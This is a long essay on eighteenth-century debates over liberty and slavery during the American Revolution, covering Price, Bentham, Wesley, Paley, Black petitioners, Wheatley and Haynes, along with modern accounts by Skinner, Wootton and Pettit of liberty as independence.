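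Skinner traces this definition to Thomas Hobbes and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf in the seventeenth century, though historians have usually treated it as an invention of the late eighteenth. In his view, followers of Hobbes and Pufendorf had brought it into English argument by the early eighteenth century, and Price's opponents later moved it to the centre of the debate.

Jeremy Bentham, later famous as the founder of utilitarianism, thought this definition of liberty was new. In March 1776, when he was a lawyer of twenty-eight, his friend John Lind, who wrote pamphlets for the government, began attacking Price in a newspaper under the name "Attilius". Bentham admired the letters, but they also caused him some alarm, because Lind had published an idea that Bentham regarded as his own. He reminded Lind that six months or a year earlier he had told him of "a kind of discovery", that liberty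 had nothing positive in it and meant only the absence of restraint. He called the definition "one of the corner stones of my system" and worried that when he used it himself, his enemies would accuse him of stealing it from a newspaper writer. He asked Lind to acknowledge him, without naming him, in a note in the pamphlet edition. Lind reprinted the attack later that year in *Three letters to Dr. Price* and thanked "a very worthy and ingenious friend".

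The two men had meanwhile improved the definition. Lind noticed that a person can lose liberty by being forced to act as well as by being prevented from acting, so he added "constraint" to "restraint". Bentham had seen the same gap and replaced both words with "coercion". A law that closes a port restrains a merchant, and a law that makes him pay a duty constrains him. Both coerce him, so on this definition both take away some of his liberty.

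The change matters for the American case because it means a tax always reduces liberty, whoever imposes it. The Massachusetts assembly and Parliament both coerce a farmer when they make him pay a shilling. He loses the same amount of liberty under each if the taxes are equal, and is freer under Parliament if its tax is lighter. By Lind's definition, a small duty does a small injury to liberty, whereas Dickinson had said that the smallness of the duties was the most alarming thing about them. The Declaratory Act did no injury by this definition, because it did not make anyone do anything.

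Price and his critics therefore disagreed about laws in general as well as about Parliament's. Price wrote in 1777 that just government "does not infringe liberty, but establishes it". Bentham's definition is plainer here, since even an excellent law against theft stops a thief from doing what he wants. But it has trouble distinguishing between two uncoerced men when one can be coerced tomorrow at somebody's whim and the other cannot. Anyone who accepts the definition and cares about that difference has to call it something other than liberty, such as security.

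### Security under good laws

Several of Price's critics did call it that, but they did not all mean the same thing by liberty, and the difference is important.

Richard Hey, a barrister and fellow of a Cambridge college, took a position close to Lind's in *Observations on the nature of civil liberty, and the principles of government* (1776). He too understood liberty as the absence of restraint. Bentham drafted a note on the pamphlet for Lind to use.

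Adam Ferguson, a professor of philosophy in Edinburgh, wrote *Remarks on a pamphlet lately published by Dr. Price* (1776) in the character of a country gentleman advising a member of Parliament. He thought civil liberty was the security of people's rights rather than a power to do what they please. He therefore thought it a mistake to measure a people's liberty by its part in making the laws, since a class with a small share of power may be very secure and one with a large share may be insecure.

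Ferguson's position is much nearer to Price's than it first seems. A power that nobody uses cannot affect liberty if liberty is only the absence of coercion, but it can affect liberty a great deal if liberty means security, because a man is less secure when someone is able to take his property without anyone's permission. Dickinson had defined a free people by the checks on its government, and Price had said that a people is free only when its liberty is secure. Ferguson could accept both statements, but he disputed whether a people needs to govern itself to be secure, which is largely a question about which institutions work.

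Price answered in 1777 that nothing else is reliable for long. Most people put up with a lot before they resist, so a ruler who fears only insurrection "can venture far without danger". An honest elected house hears of a grievance as soon as it appears and can put it right without a fight. This is a good argument for having representatives, and the 1760s give it some support. The colonists had to riot and stop buying British goods before Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, while members elected by Boston might have explained the problem quickly.

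### Wesley's money

Wesley put the case against Price most vividly, partly because he was less careful than Lind. He defined civil liberty as the liberty to dispose of one's life, person and fortune "according to our own choice, and the laws of our country". He said the colonists had all of this before the fighting started. He imagined Price objecting that the king and Parliament could take it all away. "But they do not", he answered, "and, till it is done, they are Freemen". Wesley argued that he was free now, whatever he might be later, just as he had money today even if someone might take it from him tomorrow.

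The comparison is clever, but it assumes what Price denied. The Roman slave who ran a shop had money in the same sense, though it belonged to his master. If Parliament may take whatever it likes from the colonists, they may only be holding their money for Parliament, and how much they hold doesn't settle whether they own it. Wesley could have replied that Parliament can tax every Englishman's money in the same way, and Englishmen still own theirs. Johnson made the same argument, and Dulany's answer about who shares the tax applies here too.

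Wesley also objected to how Price used the word "slave". If everyone who is not independent is a slave, he wrote, there is no free nation in Europe. Everyone in France would be a slave except the king, and everyone in Holland except the senate. If kings and senates depend on the people, as Price said they should, then "they are all slaves together". Wesley thought anyone who talked like this ought to warn readers that he was using the words in a new sense. In the ordinary sense, he thought, the Americans and the English were both free, and he told Price to look at a man chained to an oar, or at an enslaved African, if he wanted to know what slavery was.

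This is a fair objection to Sidney, who had written that liberty consists solely in independence from the will of another. Hardly anyone is independent in that way. But Price's definition, at least in its later wording, concerns a power over which people have no control. A king whose people can remove him and a people who must obey his officers depend on each other, so each has some control over the other and neither is a slave in Price's sense. That sense was at least as old as Roman law, though Wesley was probably right that a Birmingham metalworker would not have recognised it.

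Wesley thought it "possible, but not probable" that Parliament would one day tax the colonists heavily. It had never done so, he wrote: "When they do, then complain." He said Pennsylvania had always been subject to a legislature in which it had no voice, yet was perhaps freer than any other country in the world. Price had said that no country would submit to such a government for an hour without an army to compel it. Wesley replied that the colonies had submitted for more than a hundred years without one, and had seemed happy about it.

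This is strong evidence against Price's predictions. He believed that provincial government was among the worst kinds, yet this province had done extremely well under it. Dickinson would have answered with his argument from precedent, that once a heavy tax came it would be too late to complain. That is a reason to object early, but it doesn't show that a heavy tax was coming. Given the record up to 1763, Wesley's estimate of the odds seems reasonable.

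Wesley's account of what had happened since is less reassuring than he meant it to be. Price had complained that Parliament now allowed Americans to be sent to England for trial. Wesley replied that the colonists had brought this on themselves. He claimed that they had not paid a quarter of the duties they owed, and that smugglers landed shiploads of tea in Boston at noon. If an officer dared to seize the goods, the case went to a Boston jury, which Wesley compared to asking one thief whether another was a thief. He argued that the government had to either give up the customs or try the offenders elsewhere, and concluded that the colonists still had "as much liberty as their notorious offences allowed".

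He may well have been right about the smuggling. But this is almost the same story as Price's imaginary province, where juries would not convict, told from the other side. Nothing here counts as a loss under Wesley's definition, because it guarantees people only what the laws of their country leave them, and Parliament could change the laws. Even if Parliament had abolished juries in Boston entirely, people there could still have disposed of their lives and property according to their own choice and the laws.

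Wesley did not really believe that just any law would do. He thought the Dutch had been right to rebel against Spain, whose governor, the Duke of Alva, had boasted of sending more than eighteen thousand people to the hangman in five years. He also defended the Quebec Act on grounds that are hard to reconcile with his remark about the money. Parliament had done nobly, he wrote, in giving the French Canadians "not a precarious toleration, but a legal security" for their religion and their laws. If people are free until someone interferes with them, an undisturbed toleration would have left the Canadians just as free. Wesley evidently thought the legal security gave them something more, and it is hard to see what that could be except protection from a change of mind in London.

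### Thieves, pickpockets and devils

Price's critics also accused him of wanting everyone to do as he liked without restraint. Ferguson suggested that if every man in a free state is his own legislator, thieves and pickpockets have a right to make laws for themselves. Price had written that to be guided by one's own will is freedom and to be guided by another's is slavery. Wesley replied that the devils in hell would then be free, because they all follow their own wills, and the angels in heaven would be slaves.

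The objection about pickpockets annoyed Price more than anything else in the controversy, and he said he hoped the public would not wonder if he took little notice of such objections. But he replied to the general charge in the *Additional Observations*, beginning by separating what liberty is from how much it is worth. To be free, he argued, is to be able to act or not act as we think best. Everyone means this by the word, even if someone may say it isn't desirable. He was therefore willing to accept his opponents' description of his view "with a few limitations", though it was unfair.

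The main limit on a person's liberty is everyone else's equal right to liberty, since nobody can have a right to use his own in a way that takes away another's. Otherwise, Price argued, everyone would have a right to enjoy something that everyone also had a right to destroy, which is a contradiction. A man may worship as he pleases, but if his religion leads him to persecute his neighbour, liberty itself requires that the law stop him. Price thought the same held for civil life in general, where people ought to be left alone as far as they leave others alone. This answers the pickpocket example, because a law against picking pockets leaves the pickpocket free to do anything else and protects everyone else's liberty.

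Price's idea of moral liberty also accounts for the devils, although he did not mention them. He defined it as the power to do as one likes, and then claimed that nobody who acts wickedly is doing what he likes. Such a man is conscious of "a tyranny within him" that overpowers his judgement and makes him do things he hates himself for, and so is "a slave in the properest sense". By this reasoning the devils are slaves to their passions, while the angels do as they like because they want what God wants.

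This is much less convincing than the reply about the pickpocket. Many people seem to do wrong without any inner struggle. And if wicked acts never express a person's real will, a ruler who forces people to behave well could claim to be setting them free. Price would have hated that conclusion, and he ruled it out elsewhere in the tract. He wrote that nobody had ever taken superior intelligence or virtue to give a person "a claim to dominion". In a state of nature, he argued, a man who is stronger, wiser or richer than another has influence but no authority, and nobody is bound to obey him.

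He described Ferguson as one of the most candid and able of his opponents, and at the end of the tract he twice quoted Ferguson's earlier writings to support his own warnings. In one passage, Ferguson called standing armies a fatal refinement in government. In the other, Ferguson wrote that conquering and being conquered had appeared in effect the same in the history of mankind, since a nation that conquers others usually loses its own liberty.

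### Who are the people?

Wesley's most damaging argument was to ask Price who "the people" were. Price had written in his *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* that all civil government, so far as it is free, "is the creature of the people". He had called them all the members of a state, and on the next page all the individuals who compose it. Wesley pointed out that those phrases include every woman and child.

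He then estimated how many people in England were left after the usual exclusions. He supposed a population of eight million. Excluding women, "for want of a beard", removes half. Excluding males under twenty-one, for want of a stiff beard, removes perhaps two million more. Three quarters of the remaining two million men are excluded because they have no freehold worth forty shillings a year. That leaves half a million, or one person in sixteen, as "the people" from whom all power is supposed to come.

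Wesley did not accept lack of wisdom as a reason to deny women and boys of nineteen the right to choose their governors. He replied that most voters lacked wisdom too, and that it was irrelevant because Price had based the right on human nature, which women share. He answered those who said that the law excluded the poor by asking whether the poor had consented to that law. Their ancestors might have, but Price had taught that no generation can give away the liberty of the next. By Price's own principle, the laws that kept most Englishmen from voting did not bind them.

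Wesley thought that any principle that led to votes for women must be false, since nobody had ever defended such a thing, "nor probably ever will". He preferred to say that all power comes from God. He also argued that the people could not have given rulers the power to put people to death, because no man has a right to take his own life and nobody can give a ruler a right he does not have himself. He thought English history supported this view too. The people had not chosen William the Conqueror or Henry VII. General Monk and his soldiers had brought back Charles II, and a Convention, not the people, had given the crown to William III in 1689. The only ruler Wesley could think of whom the people had really put in power was Masaniello, who led a revolt in Naples in the previous century.

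Price had an excellent reply to the part about God. If rulers are God's agents, he wrote in 1777, we need to know how to recognise them. They cannot be whoever holds power, because that "would legalize the American Congress". They ought at least to be wiser and better than other people, but few of the rulers then in office would pass that test. If they inherit their power from Adam, as Filmer had thought, then there is one rightful monarch of the whole world and nobody knows who he is. Wesley was particularly badly placed to answer this, because he had just shown that English kings commonly got their thrones by force, and he also wanted to say that the Congress had usurped an illegal authority.

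Price did less well on the question of who the people were. He explained that when he called men equal he meant grown men, who could acquire property and direct their own conduct. That definition excludes children but not women who can do those things, and Price gave no reason for excluding women. As for men without property, he recommended a pamphlet by the reformer John Cartwright as proof that complete representation was practicable, but he also said he could be almost satisfied with the existing number of voters if they were independent men from every part of the country, voting fairly. He could not say that and also hold that everyone without a vote was a slave, except in a rather mild sense of the word.

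Wesley was right that Price's principle went much further than Price did, but wrong to think this refuted it. Nearly every country that holds elections now lets women and landless men vote, the consequence that seemed absurd to Wesley in 1776.

### Burke and Paley on abstract definitions

By 1777 Burke was tired of the whole debate. In his *Letter to the Sheriffs of Bristol*, he defended to his constituents his years of opposition to the government's American policy. He complained of people who had disputed "whether liberty be a positive or a negative idea", and whether all a man's property is the alms of his government. The first phrase fits Lind's pamphlet, and the second fits a claim in an earlier book by Lind that property and civil rights are gifts from civil governors. But Burke thought such extremes had provoked opposite ones, from writers who call every government a tyranny if it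 does not match their theories. He probably had Price in mind.

Burke thought that civil freedom comes in degrees, mixes with other things, and takes a different shape in each community. In his view, both sides were wrong to treat it like a proposition in geometry, which is either true or false. He said that, for any practical purpose, a free government is what the people think it is, and that they are the proper judges.

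Price had some defence, because he too thought that liberty came in degrees. Burke's test also gives the colonists what they wanted without any theory. They did not think a government that taxed them from London was free, so for practical purposes it was not. But the test only works when people are discontented, because under it a people that had come to accept its masters would be free. Price had written that the British themselves might already have lost the securities of their liberty without noticing, and Burke's rule gives no way to tell whether he was right.

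In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy*, published in 1785, after the war, the Anglican clergyman William Paley proposed a definition of civil liberty to replace those he found troublesome. He said that people have civil liberty when the only laws restraining them are ones that do the public more good than harm. Under this definition, a useless law reduces liberty even if it is trivial, while a useful law does not. Paley therefore disagreed with both Bentham and Price.

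Paley admitted that people often mean something else by "liberty". In 1772 the king of Sweden had taken most of the Swedish parliament's power. Everyone said that the Swedes had lost their liberty, although by Paley's account they lived under the same laws as before, or milder ones. They had lost their security against bad laws in the future. Paley thought this was a perfectly good use of the word, and Dickinson and Priestley had used it in nearly the same way. He objected to writers who said that liberty *is* having a vote, or *is* consenting to every law. He thought they had confused liberty with one of the things that protect it. Since no government can get everyone's consent to every law, he argued, such definitions "inflame expectations that can never be gratified" and cause complaints that no ruler, however wise or kind, can remove.

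The last point is only partly fair. Some of Price's phrases did suggest that liberty requires each person to agree to each law, in which case nobody could ever be free. But the colonists wanted their own elected assemblies to set their taxes, as those assemblies had done for generations, and any British ministry could have granted that. And a definition is not wrong just because it makes people discontented. Price had said as much when he separated what liberty is from what it is worth.

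Paley's distinction between liberty and its safeguards is the more serious challenge. It led him to conclude that if a despotic prince were likely to look after his people's welfare as carefully as an elected assembly would, absolute government would be no less free than the purest democracy. He valued assemblies because he thought they generally took more care. Price would still have called the prince's subjects slaves. Evidence about how princes behave could not have settled their disagreement, because Paley had already supposed that this one would behave well.

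## Whether the word slavery was justified while Africans were enslaved

The subjects of Paley's imaginary prince owned their houses, and nobody could sell their children. In the American colonies around 1775, about half a million people, roughly one in five of the population, were enslaved and could be sold. Many of the colonists who called themselves slaves saw these people every day, and some owned them.

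The number of people enslaved in 1775 is an estimate, because nobody counted the whole country until 1790. A table in *Populations of Great Britain and America*, an encyclopedia entry that Michael Bellesiles revised, gives 524,588 Black people out of 2,466,197 that year. J. David Hacker, a historian of population, assumes that about two per cent of Black Americans were free in 1770 and five per cent in 1780, which would mean about half a million were enslaved in 1775. The Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics* gives 575,420 Black people out of 2,780,369 in 1780. The text of the encyclopedia entry puts the number enslaved at 460,000, and Facing South's *Slavery and the American Revolution* (2012) puts it at 450,000, but both figures look too low beside the tables.

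In the 1775 table, Black people made up 60 per cent of the population in South Carolina, 42 per cent in Virginia and under two per cent in Massachusetts. But Engerman, Sutch and Wright point out in *Slavery* that slavery existed in every colony and lasted until after the Revolution. In Hopkins's Rhode Island, about six per cent of the people were Black, and merchants shipped rum to Africa to buy slaves. They made the rum from molasses, the import whose duty Hopkins had protested.

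### The drivers of negroes

In *Taxation No Tyranny*, Johnson asked why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from "the drivers of negroes". People usually quote the question alone as a charge of hypocrisy, which it is, but the lines before it in George Mason University's *Selections from Samuel Johnson* show that he was also answering friends of America. They had warned that if Parliament subdued the colonists, the British might lose their own liberty next. Johnson replied that if slavery was so contagious, it was odd that people who lived surrounded by it were so keen on freedom.

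Otis wrote in his pamphlet of 1764 that all colonists, white or black, are born free by the law of nature. He ridiculed the idea that a man's hair or colour could make it right to enslave him, and he warned that people who barter away other men's liberty every day will soon care little for their own. Burke told the House of Commons nearly the opposite in March 1775. He said that freedom was a kind of rank in Virginia and the Carolinas, so the masters there were prouder and more jealous of it than other people. Burke's explanation fits the behaviour of Virginia's planters better, but it also implies that they had a reason to keep other people beneath them, because they valued freedom as a rank.

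Josiah Tucker, the dean of Gloucester, also accused the Americans of not minding slavery so long as they were free and had "the power of enslaving others". Laborde (2025) quotes the remark in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, a comment on Skinner's latest book. The accusation was fair to many of them, including Washington, Jefferson and Dickinson, who all owned people while they protested that Parliament was enslaving the colonists. But it was unfair to Price and Priestley, who lived in England and owned nobody.

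Parliament's side was open to the same charge. Harvard Library's *Later Johnson* describes Johnson as a fierce opponent of slavery, and in the same pamphlet he spoke well of a proposal to free and arm the colonists' slaves. But the government that had asked him to write it ruled Caribbean islands where most people were enslaved, and British ships were carrying tens of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic every year. In November 1775 Lord Dunmore, the royal governor of Virginia, promised freedom to slaves who reached the British lines, but Facing South notes that the offer covered only those whose owners were rebels.

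Hypocrisy is a fault in the person who makes an argument. A slaveholder who says that nobody should live at another's mercy condemns himself, but he may still be right about Parliament.

### Playing upon words

Wesley's objection is harder to answer. *A Calm Address to Our American Colonies* (1775), his shortened version of Johnson's pamphlet, reached far more readers than the original. Over 100,000 copies circulated within a year, according to Wesley's Heritage. In an early printing, Wesley doesn't mention African slavery. He asks the colonists what more liberty they could want, since every one of them, "high or low", enjoyed the fruit of his labour. Yet he had attacked slavery and the slave trade only a year earlier in *Thoughts upon slavery*, so he evidently did not have the enslaved in mind when he addressed his "brethren and countrymen".

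Caleb Evans, a Baptist minister, attacked Wesley in *A Letter to the Rev. Mr. John Wesley*, and Wesley printed an answer at the front of a new edition of the *Address*. He wrote that an African in America, fainting under his load and bleeding under the lash, shows what a slave is. He agreed that this man differed from his master, since the master was screaming about murder and slavery while the slave "silently bleeds and dies". The English have liberty, Wesley argued, because they go where they like and enjoy the fruit of their labours, and the African is a slave because he does neither. He concluded that the outcry in America was "mere rant, and playing upon words".

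This objection applies just as well to a colonist who had never owned anyone. A merchant who pays a tax of threepence a pound on tea can truthfully be called a slave only if the word is so broad that we learn very little about the life of a man on a rice plantation when he is called one.

Price could have replied that one word may cover both mild and terrible cases. A doctor who calls a cold an illness isn't misleading anybody, even though the plague is an illness too. But "illness" doesn't make people think of the plague, whereas "slavery" did make them think of the lash, and the pamphleteers were glad that it did. Dickinson would hardly have needed to say that he spoke "with grief" if he had only meant that Americans lacked control over some of their laws.

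Wesley's definition doesn't fit chattel slavery very well either. In colonial towns, owners often hired their slaves out, and some let a slave find his own work and lodging and keep part of his wages. Such a man went more or less where he liked and enjoyed some of the fruit of his labour, so he was partly free by Wesley's test. But his owner could still sell him at any time. He was much like the Roman slave who ran a shop, and the Roman definition explains why both were slaves.

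### The petitions, Wheatley and Haynes

Although enslaved people had the best reason to call the colonists' complaint empty, several whose writings survive accepted the principle behind it and asked the colonists to apply it to them.

In January 1773 a man who signed himself Felix petitioned the governor and legislature of Massachusetts on behalf of the province's slaves. "We have no Property! We have no Wives! No Children!" he wrote. In April four men, including Felix Holbrook, told the legislators that they expected "great things" from men who had made a noble stand against being enslaved. They pointed out that even the Spaniards, who they said lacked such sublime ideas of freedom, let slaves work for themselves one day a week to buy their liberty.

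In a third petition, in May 1774, slaves called themselves a freeborn people who had never forfeited their freedom by any agreement. Price soon made a similar argument for the colonists when he denied that their ancestors could have signed away their liberty. The petitioners also complained that their marriages lasted only as long as their masters thought proper, and that owners took their children and sent them many miles away.

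Prince Hall and other Black men in Boston petitioned the Massachusetts legislature again in January 1777. They wrote that every principle on which America had acted against Britain "pleads stronger than a thousand arguments" in their favour, and asked for their own freedom and for their children to be free at twenty-one. The legislature did not free them. In 1783, according to Engerman and colleagues, judges ruled that the state's new constitution had abolished slavery by declaring all men free and equal.

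Phillis Wheatley came about as close to being a well-treated slave as anyone in Boston. Traders brought her from West Africa as a child, and her owners' daughter taught her English and Latin. She published a book of poems in 1773, and the Zinn Education Project's *Phillis Wheatley Pens Letter on Natural Rights of African Americans* dates her freedom to shortly afterwards. In her *Letter to Reverend Samuel Occum*, written in February 1774 to a Mohegan Presbyterian minister, she said that God has put a love of freedom in every human breast. It is "impatient of Oppression, and pants for Deliverance", and she told "our Modern Egyptians" that it lived in Africans too. She added drily that it took no philosopher to see how well the cry for liberty agreed with the exercise of oppressive power over others.

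Wheatley made the same charge a year before Johnson did, but she sympathised with the colonists. In a poem in her book, she told Lord Dartmouth, the minister for the colonies, that America need no longer dread a tyranny that meant to enslave it. She explained that she loved freedom because she had been snatched from her parents in Africa, and she imagined her father's grief. She was willing to call what the colonists feared slavery, though nothing in their lives matched the capture she remembered.

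Lemuel Haynes, the son of a Black father and a white mother, had been an indentured servant in Massachusetts until 1774 and then served with the American forces. In *Liberty Further Extended* (1776) he argued at length for abolition, though the essay stayed in manuscript for two centuries. He put the Declaration of Independence's sentence about equality at the head of it. His argument ran as follows:

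1. Liberty is a gift from God, so only God may take it away, and a human law that contradicts God's is void.
2. God made all nations "of one Blood", so liberty is as precious to a black man as to a white one.
3. No Englishman can point to a grant that gives him a better natural right than an African's.
4. A person may forfeit his liberty by crime, but Africans as a people have done nothing to forfeit theirs.
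5. So Africans have a right to liberty, and keeping slaves is unlawful.

Haynes then answered the excuses slave owners gave. Some said that Black people descended from Canaan, who is cursed with servitude in the Bible. Haynes replied that nobody knew this, and that Christ's coming had ended the curse anyway. Others said they had bought their slaves from the slaves' own parents. Haynes thought this was mostly false, and he asked what right parents had to sell a child.

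Haynes called slavery a "much greater oppression" than the one the colonists were fighting. He listed "being under the absolute control of another" among its miseries, a phrase Sidney or Price could have written. But he said much more about harms that the colonial pamphlets hardly mention. Traders stirred up wars in Africa to get captives and shackled them together in pairs. By the accounts he trusted, as many as a third died on the voyage. In America, owners separated husbands from wives and parents from children by hundreds of miles.

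Samuel Hopkins, a white minister in Newport (not the governor), said that Africans who heard the "sons of liberty" were shocked by the indifference to their own "abject slavery and utter wretchedness". The Norton Anthology of American Literature's *Phillis Wheatley* (2022) quotes the passage.

### Price in 1784

After the war Price wrote a book of advice for the new country, *Observations on the Importance of the American Revolution* (1784), in which he called the slave trade "cruel, wicked, and diabolical". He said that until the Americans abolished slavery, they would not seem to deserve the liberty they had fought for. He argued that if they had a right to hold any men in slavery, others might have had a right to hold them in slavery.

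Americans owned Africans and nobody had owned the Americans, so "slavery" has two meanings in Price's argument. The argument still works if he says "rule without consent" instead, because ownership is a very extreme form of such rule, and a person who claims the right to rule others without their consent cannot object on principle when someone does the same to him.

Price held to his principle but thought that emancipation would have to come gradually, as fast as circumstances allowed. He had never asked the colonists to be so patient about their own freedom. He also recommended Britain's example, because he believed that any slave who set foot there became free. This overstated a court decision of 1772 and ignored the British ships in the slave trade. Jefferson warned him that few readers south of the Chesapeake would agree with him about slavery.

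Jefferson was right about the South. Laborde writes that republicanism shaped the American Revolution without challenging racial slavery, but that claim is too strong for the North. Vermont prohibited slavery in 1777. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1780 that freed the children of slaves when they reached twenty-eight, and New Jersey, the last northern state to act, began gradual emancipation in 1804. The colonists' principle helped free some people, but very slowly, and mostly where owners had less to lose.

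### How historians read the word

Bailyn read "slavery" as a technical term in eighteenth-century politics for life under arbitrary power, so he thought the colonists meant it literally. He also found that as the crisis went on, many of them could no longer ignore the enslavement of Africans in their own households.

Peter Dorsey's *Common Bondage* (2009) gives more weight to the enslavement of Africans. It treats the word as a metaphor that owed much of its force to what readers knew about the lives of actual slaves, and there is good evidence for this. In 1765 John Adams, posing as a plain farmer in a newspaper, wrote that "we won't be their negroes". Washington told a friend in 1774 that if Virginians gave way, custom would make them as tame and abject as "the blacks we rule over with such arbitrary sway". Washington's sentence also supports Bailyn's reading, because the technical definition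 is about arbitrary power. That definition explains why low taxes did not reassure the colonists, but the word also frightened them because they knew how slaves lived.

Washington's word "tame" fits a belief that François Furstenberg's *Beyond Freedom and Slavery* (2003) found among Americans, that virtuous people keep their freedom by resisting. On this view, anyone who went on living in slavery had, in a sense, chosen it. This made the enslavement of Africans look like their own fault.

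Laborde finds a similar danger in the whole tradition that Skinner describes. Its writers, including Price and Priestley, held that dependence makes people timid and servile. A slaveholder could accept this and conclude that his slaves were not ready for freedom. Laborde answers that slaves regularly revolted. Haynes had made the same point in 1776, when he described captives who rose against the crews of slave ships and others who killed themselves. He thought a master could no more make a man accept such obedience willingly than stop his breathing without causing a convulsion.

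Laborde does not think that liberty as independence depends on having slaves to look down on. Renaissance Florence was a republic without being a slave society, and the slave society of colonial Brazil was not a republic. She notes that defenders of the rival view of liberty often had nothing to say about enslaved Africans either. But she thinks that writers who made dependence the chief evil of slavery "drastically underestimated" its horrors. Enslaved people lost their families, their names and their legal existence, and owners treated them as things. In her view, the talk about slaves with benevolent masters may have helped readers forget this.

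### Dependence, sale and the lash

Laborde is right that nobody could learn what a plantation was like from Dickinson or Price. But dependence may not have been a minor part of what was wrong there. The petitioners of 1774 said that they were married only for as long as their masters thought proper, and this was true of every enslaved couple in Massachusetts, including those whom nobody had separated. A couple might live together for thirty years under a kind owner, but if he died in debt, his creditors could sell them to different buyers. Even the luckiest slaves had something to fear, because the law let owners decide such things alone.

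But a child whose owner has sold her away from her family is much worse off than one whose owner has the power to sell her but hasn't. Defining slavery as dependence on an owner's will explains how such things could happen, but it leaves out most of the suffering they caused.

The colonists' dependence also covered much less of their lives. Parliament claimed power over them in all cases, but nobody proposed to sell them or take away their children. They could marry, own land, sue their neighbours and publish pamphlets against Parliament. Parliament could not tax them unless they tolerated it to some degree, whereas a planter with an overseer could interfere with anything his slaves did at any time. If slavery means living at another's will, it surely matters how much of a person's life the other can control.

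Price could have allowed for this, because he thought slavery came in degrees. But he also said that the Americans would be *totally* enslaved if they submitted to Parliament, and anyone who had seen slavery in South Carolina would have known this was false. Skinner draws a clearer line by keeping "proper" slavery, as Laborde reports, for people who are someone's property and treating dependence as a separate idea. She asks whether admitting degrees of dependence means giving up the sharp Roman division between free and unfree. It probably does, but Price had already given it up, and the colonists could have done the same without losing much.

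### Slavery or unfreedom

The colonists could have made their argument without the word slavery. They could have said that anyone who lives under a power he cannot control is to that extent unfree, and that they lived under such a power. Evidence of light taxes would answer this version no better than the original, and Wesley could no longer complain that they were playing upon words. The case against chattel slavery would survive too, since people who will not accept a little unfreedom can hardly defend keeping others almost wholly unfree.

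Without the word slavery, the colonists would have had a harder time justifying war. They took it for granted that a people may fight to avoid slavery, but it is much harder to say how much lesser unfreedom justifies a war, especially for writers who had accepted Parliament's control over their trade without complaint. They would have had to weigh the power they objected to against the harm of getting rid of it, and to rely far more on their predictions of what Parliament would do next. Wesley told them in the *Calm Address* that even if Parliament one day taxed them as heavily as Ireland or Scotland, leaving the empire would be worse than the taxes. That advice was contemptible to people who believed they were about to become slaves, but they would have owed him an answer if they had expected only to be somewhat less free than the English.

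## What the complaint was about: dependence, self-government or inferior status

Even without the word slavery, the colonists would have needed to say what Parliament was doing wrong. This was easy in 1774, after Parliament had closed a port and rewritten a constitution. It is much harder if, as Dickinson asked his readers to suppose, the taxes are light and the government spends them well. Some modern writers think the wrong was that the colonists depended on someone else's will. Others think it was that they did not govern themselves, or that they ranked below people who were no better than they were. By all three accounts the Parliament of 1774 was in the wrong, but the accounts differ about a ruler who behaves better.

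### Free persons and free choices

Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that we should first ask whether someone is a free person, meaning that nobody holds arbitrary power over him, though we usually start by asking whether anything stops him from acting as he likes. A free person can lose a choice and still be a free person. If a colony's own assembly bans the sale of rum on Sundays, its tavern keepers have one option fewer, but they do not become anyone's dependants. Someone who is not a free person never acts purely on his own will, because he also needs the permission, even if silent, of whoever has power over him. Skinner therefore counts the servants of a kind master and the subjects of an enlightened despot as unfree, even if hardly anything restrains them.

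This fits what Hopkins said about the good master very well. The wrong is the subjects' status, which good laws don't change. Skinner also claims that nearly everyone in Britain understood liberty this way until the end of the eighteenth century, when fear of democracy drove the idea out.

David Wootton's review in Engelsberg Ideas disputes Skinner's history. Wootton looked through the period's pamphlets and sermons and found about a dozen British texts that Skinner does not mention and that do not fit his scheme. One is by Thomas Rutherforth, later a professor of divinity, who published lectures on natural law in the 1750s. Rutherforth defined liberty as the absence of constraint and thought individuals could have civil liberty even under an absolute monarch, if the monarch ruled by laws made for the good of all. But he denied that the society as a whole was free under such a monarch, and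 he thought its members could not count on their own liberty unless the society was free. Priestley came close to saying the same, so the idea was hardly eccentric.

Wootton also objects that defining liberty as independence doesn't establish that everyone ought to have it, since the Romans prized independence and owned slaves. Showing that a mild ruler *wrongs* his subjects requires a further premise, that they have a right to independence which they cannot give up, or at least have never given up. Price supplied one when he argued that no generation can sign away the liberty of the next. According to Wootton, Skinner does not want to rely on natural rights, and at the end of his book he appeals instead to legal liberties that have proved their value over time. Wootton thinks this appeal is of little use to people who don't live in an old parliamentary democracy or republic. It would not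 have helped the colonists much either, since they and Parliament disagreed about which legal liberties the colonists had.

On Skinner's account, a person can be free under laws he did not choose, so long as a truly representative body makes them. But Wootton points out that people may think a majority has no right to decide questions of religion, conscience or sexual orientation for them. If an honestly elected Parliament fined a Dissenting minister for his beliefs, he would not feel much freer because he had voted. If Skinner replied that the majority held arbitrary power over the minister, he would have to admit that elections are not enough to make a person free.

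### Power at will

Pettit has worked on a theory of this kind for thirty years, and he restated it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium. On his account, one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, or more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her say what she likes. He says she has latitude but not liberty, because what she may say ultimately depends on the employer's will.

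Such a power makes someone an unfree *person* only if it reaches what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house, making contracts and associating with others. People have enough security in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They don't need protection against trivial penalties. A tax of threepence on a pound of tea was probably trivial by this standard, but Parliament claimed a power that also covered the colonists' property, trials and assemblies.

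Subjects' contentment makes no difference to whether they are free. In his earlier essay, Pettit repeats an objection by the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin that if being free meant getting what one prefers, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Likewise, the colonists could not have freed themselves by learning to love Parliament, and Poivre's Chinese farmers were not free just because they never worried about higher taxes.

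Pettit's theory also helps separate two claims that the pamphleteers kept conflating. He distinguishes the possibility *that* somebody may acquire power over us from the possibility *for* somebody who already has it to interfere if he chooses. We should worry about the first in proportion to how likely it is. The same is true of the second, but it also gives us a complaint that doesn't depend on the odds, because we are already in someone's power. Hopkins makes this complaint in his remark about the good master, while his forecast about British elections concerns the odds. Dickinson's argument from precedent was partly a fear that Parliament would *acquire* a power it had so far only claimed.

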